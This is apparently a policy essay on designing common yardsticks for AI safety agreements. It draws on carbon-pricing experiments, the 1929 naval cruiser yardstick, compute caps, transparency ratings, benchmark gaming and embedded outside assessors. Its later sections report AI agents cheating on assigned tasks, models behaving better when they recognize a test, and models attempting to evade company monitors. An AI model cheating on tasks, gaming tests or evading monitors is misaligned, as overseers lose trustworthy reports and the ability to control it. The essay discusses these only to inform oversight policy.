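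Now suppose that everyone pays only the lowest pledge. If the player with the lowest pledge raises it by a dollar, all ten pay a dollar more, and that player gets back $2. A high pledge is also safe, because a player who pledges more than the others still pays only what they pay. All ten can therefore pledge $10 and end up with $20 each.

Real parties have unequal stakes. Suppose a unit of effort by any of three countries is worth 5 to country A, 6 to B and 7 to C. Each additional unit is harder for a country than the last, so its fifth unit imposes a burden of 5 on it, its sixth a burden of 6, and so on.

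| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort if each decides alone | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Common level each would prefer | 15 | 18 | 21 | |
| Effort if a majority picks the common level | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Effort if the lowest proposal binds everyone | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |

Acting alone, A stops at 5 because a sixth unit would cost 6 and bring A only 5. Under a common level, each extra unit from A comes with one from B and one from C, so it is worth 15 to A. The best level for the group is 18, which the majority picks here because B's stake happens to equal the average. If the stakes were 5, 5 and 8, the best level would still be 18, but the majority would pick 15. In Weitzman's formal model, the vote also comes close to the best price when the median stake is close to the average.

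Experiments support the argument, at least in the laboratory. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, had 212 people negotiate contributions to a shared project in groups of four with unequal stakes. These are the results when the organizers enforced the agreements:

| What the group negotiated | Took part in the talks | Average commitment, as a share of the best level | Average contribution, as a share of the best level |
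|---|---|---|---|
| One minimum for everyone | 82% | 73% | 83% |
| A separate pledge by each person | 83% | 40% | 45% |
| A joint deal tailored to each person | 88% | 33% | 48% |

The tailored deals failed mainly because people couldn't agree on them. Only 43 percent of those negotiations produced a deal, but when they did, commitments were at 87 percent of the best level. The single minimum also did best when nobody enforced the agreements.

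*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) describes an experiment closer to real diplomacy, in which students at six universities spent a day representing ten countries (counting the EU as one). The committees that negotiated a uniform carbon price agreed on larger emissions cuts for 2050 than those that negotiated national pledges, and more countries joined. This was partly because delegates for fossil fuel exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Russia offered to join in exchange for a lower price, which weakened the commitment.

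Weitzman concedes there is "no airtight logic" behind the proposal. It needs a binding agreement and a penalty for countries that stay out, such as the tariffs the economist William Nordhaus has suggested. The students' instructions assumed both. Observers also have to be able to see the price. In *Global Carbon Pricing*, Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole prefer an international system of tradable permits because they think it would be easier to monitor.

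A limit on the world's total emissions is also a single number, but it works less well than a price because somebody has to divide the total among countries. Weitzman expects each country to fight for a larger share or a more favorable baseline. A single number helps only if every party can tell from it what to do without a second negotiation.

### Which AI quantity could play the part

A cap on training compute passes that test, since every developer can face the same limit on a single training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for treaties that would regulate models above some amount of compute. The lowest thresholds ranged from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so parties could agree to use a compute threshold and still disagree widely about its value. The proposals would also revise the threshold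 as algorithms improve, in one case at a yearly meeting in Geneva, so the parties would have to negotiate it repeatedly.

Unlike a carbon price, which every polluter pays on every ton, a compute cap places no burden on a developer that can't reach it. If company A can train with $10^{26}$ FLOP and company B with only $10^{25}$, B can propose a cap of $10^{25}$, give up nothing for now and keep A from using its extra compute. A will want a cap of at least $10^{26}$. B's proposal restrains only A, so the countervailing force is missing for B. The perplexity limit that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed has the same weakness.

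Anthropic is trying out a waiting period before a new model helps build its successors. This looks more promising if it applies to all frontier developers, as Amodei has proposed. Each extra day of waiting would then delay a developer and all its rivals by a day per model, which is close to the structure of the carbon price. The wait would also leave developers in roughly the same order, and they seem to fear losing their place more than anything else.

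The burden still wouldn't be equal. A developer that builds four models a year would wait four times as often as one that builds a single model, and a company outside the agreement would gain an advantage over both. Developers could also argue about which models count as "new". And a waiting period doesn't measure how well a developer uses the time, so it could be only one part of an agreement.

### The naval yardstick of 1929

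The United States and Britain once tried to value large and small cruisers on a common scale. Their 1922 treaty with Japan, France and Italy had fixed ratios for battleships and aircraft carriers but did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, the next largest warships. The Americans had few overseas bases and wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns and a long range. The British wanted many smaller ones to patrol their shipping routes. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed over this disagreement. The Americans had proposed at most 300,000 tons of cruisers for each side, and the British claimed about 600,000.

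In April 1929 the American diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed a "yardstick" that would convert different cruisers into equivalent tons. Equality would then mean equal fighting strength, and each navy could build the ships that suited it. In a State Department telegram of July 11, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), Secretary of State Henry Stimson said that the formula should use displacement (a ship's weight), guns and age, and that nobody expected "a mathematical nicety". A second State Department telegram with the same title used a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard and left naval experts to decide how much to subtract for age and smaller guns.

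One simple formula of this kind is

$$V = D \times a \times g$$

where $D$ is the displacement in tons, $a$ is a factor for age and $g$ is a factor for guns. A new heavy cruiser of 10,000 tons has both factors equal to 1 and counts as 10,000.

The Americans disagreed about the factors even among themselves. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, Jones thought a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value at the end of its 20-year life, while the General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy, said 50 percent. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because it fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle range. On Jones's figures, a 20-year-old light cruiser of 5,000 tons counts as

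$$5{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.96 = 2{,}880$$

With the Board's age factor it counts as 2,400. Across 20 such ships the difference is 9,600 tons, almost a whole new heavy cruiser.

The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, gave the guns much more weight. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that he thought one heavy cruiser equaled between two and a half and four and a half light ones. With Jones's gun factor, it equals only about one and a half new light cruisers of 7,000 tons. Each valuation suited the side that offered it, because counting light cruisers almost in full made Britain's fleet look large, while counting a heavy cruiser as several light ones did the same for the American fleet. MacDonald compared the two governments to the fox and the stork in the fable, who each served dinner in a dish from which only the host could eat.

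The two sides never agreed on the factors. Braisted found that the Americans kept their values secret from the British while using them to judge British offers. The General Board thought a formula based on tonnage, age and guns was the worst available measure, since two of the three factors were subjective. Stimson later recalled that even Jones, who may have thought of the idea, once called it "camouflage". *Dawes’ Naval “Yardstick”* reported that Charles Dawes, the ambassador in London, had said publicly that he would expect a joint commission of naval experts to fail to agree on a yardstick.

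Agreement came from ordinary bargaining. *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State* relays a letter in which Gibson suggested that the yardstick would be easier to apply if Britain first made a political concession by accepting an American lead in heavy cruisers. By September, Britain had reduced its demand to 339,000 tons, and the remaining dispute was whether the United States would have 18 heavy cruisers or 21.

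The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set separate limits for heavy and light cruisers. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the tonnages:

| | Heavy cruisers allowed | Heavy tonnage | Light tonnage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

The separate limits also helped with Japan, which wanted 70 percent of the American level while the Americans favored 60. Japan got 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and 70 percent in light ones.

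A small part of the yardstick survived. The treaty let the United States exchange any of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers each. At that rate, a ton of light cruiser was worth about two-thirds of a ton of heavy cruiser, far below Jones's 0.96. If the United States had exchanged all three, its total would have been 338,998 tons, almost exactly Britain's 339,000. The negotiators seem to have chosen the total first and calculated the rate from it.

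AI developers are in a similar position, since each knows in advance which exchange rate between audits, delays and security would suit it. They may find it easier to agree on a separate minimum for each of the three and use an exchange rate only for the last few items in dispute.

### Whether public ratings change conduct

A public rating doesn't need the parties' consent, so nobody has to bargain over its formula. If it affects their behavior at all, it does so through embarrassment and pressure from customers and investors.

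The best evidence that public rating can work comes from environmental ratings. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, tracked toxic chemical emissions at several hundred American companies after the rating agency KLD extended its coverage to many it hadn't rated before. Companies that received poor ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies with cheap ways to improve.

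Chatterji and Toffel judged the companies by their emissions, not by their later ratings. A company that had only learned to fill in KLD's forms better would not have shown up as an improvement. (The companies reported the emissions themselves, but to the government under a legal duty.)

AI has no equally good study, but the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some evidence. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes/no indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data. There have been rounds in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Six companies appear in all three:

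| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies in the round | 37 | 58 | 40 |

In the 2025 round IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The rise in 2024 was in one sense a success for public rating. Most of it came from companies answering the researchers' questions. For that round, the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Without those disclosures, the average score would have been about 41, only 4 points above the first round.

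That is a real gain for an index of transparency, but it doesn't show that any company changed how it built or tested models. A developer that publishes its energy use for the first time earns a point even if it uses as much energy as before.

The average score for all companies fell by 18 points in 2025, but the average for the six that took part throughout fell by only 11. Much of the rest came from a change in the mix of companies, including the arrival of xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers had also added indicators on data acquisition and on how people use the models. But the new indicators alone can't easily explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 when Amazon lost only 2 points. Any pressure the index created in 2024 wasn't enough to keep Meta disclosing at the same rate.

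Chatterji and Toffel's finding about cheap improvements may explain part of this pattern. Answering a questionnaire takes little effort, at least when the answers aren't commercially sensitive. Revealing the training data could help competitors and invite lawsuits, which may well hurt a company more than a poor score would.

### How a target spoils a measure

Any measure that people use to reward or punish tends to become less accurate. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Before anyone rewards a test score, careful companies tend to score well because they are careful. Once the score brings customers or lighter regulation, companies look for the cheapest way to raise it. If $1 million adds one point when spent on better safeguards and three when spent on practicing for the test, scores will rise but may become a worse measure of how careful companies are.

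Tuning to a test has happened in AI, publicly and with high stakes. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was optimized for conversation, and it reached second place in April 2025. The version Meta released to the public later ranked around 32nd.

Selective disclosure can raise a score even without any tuning. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before launching Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor, and the Arena's operators disputed some of their conclusions. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about 20 points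 above the variant's true level.

A company can also choose which scores to compare. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, its chart of math competition results showed Grok's score based on its most common answer across 64 attempts at each question. The chart left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's o3-mini. On first attempts, o3-mini at its highest setting scored higher than Grok.

New test questions can reveal some gaming. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new grade-school math problems to match a popular benchmark. Some families of models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, probably because the old ones had leaked into their training data. The strongest models showed little or no drop, so a high score on an old test isn't always a sign of gaming.

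Limits in a treaty would create the same incentives. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a compute cap that rises once the parties meet some condition, such as progress in safety research. Companies that want to build larger models would work hard to meet the condition "irrespective of the intent behind it". Companies that benefit from the cap might work just as hard to show that nobody had met it. Finke therefore wants a condition that stays accurate under pressure from both groups, and warns that the conditions easiest to verify are often not the most accurate.

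A secret test is harder to practice for, but outsiders can't inspect it for mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, keep the other questions private, and replace the private ones regularly. The tester should also test the same model that customers get, and the developer should commit in advance to publishing every result.

### Ratings of policies compared with tests of models

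A test of a model's behavior avoids one problem with rating a company's policies, which is that a company can write a good policy and not follow it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they are given. It covers 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
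| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic here, but the AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first. Both rankings can be right, because the index covers governance, disclosure and plans for controlling future systems, none of which affects whether a particular agent cheats today. Cheating is also only one kind of bad behavior, and a model that rarely cheats might still help someone build a weapon. The index's evidence is also months older than Fable 5.2.

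Another difficulty is that Google has no single cheating rate. The gap between its two models' rates is larger than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's. If customers gave 90 percent of their tasks to Gemini 4 Neon and 10 percent to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the combined rate would be about 13.5 percent, but with an even split it would be 35.4 percent. A policy rating gives Google the same grade in both cases.

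Model tests can also be inaccurate, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and this error may be largest for the most capable models. That makes a company's monitoring policies more important, since monitoring also covers what the model does after the test. Gray Swan's figures are probably the better guide for someone choosing an agent this month. They are less useful for deciding which company to trust with a much more powerful model next year, because they give little evidence of who would delay its release if something went wrong.

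### Assessors inside the companies

Policy ratings and public model tests don't cover what happens inside a company before a release. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outside assessors look at this.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

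With this kind of access, assessors could check the dates of a delay, test unreleased models before the company uses them for its own research, and compare a written safety procedure with what employees did. That comparison would give policy raters much better evidence. But each check depends on what the agreement covers, and "employee-like" access can still vary, because companies don't show every employee everything.

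The effect of a redaction depends on what it removes. Suppose an assessor finds that a company's monitor caught 80 of a model's 100 attempts to evade it. Cutting the description of the 20 successful attempts protects the company and leaves the result usable, but without the number 80, readers can't compare the company with any other. A report could reduce suspicion by marking and explaining each redaction, and the assessor could say whether the missing text would change the conclusion. Delays need similar treatment, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model's release.

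METR works inside both companies, so it may be best placed to test each company's models against that company's own monitor and publish the two catch rates side by side. Both companies would have to agree to the same test and the same redaction rules. If only one agreement covered unreleased models, the other company might look safer only because METR had seen less of it.
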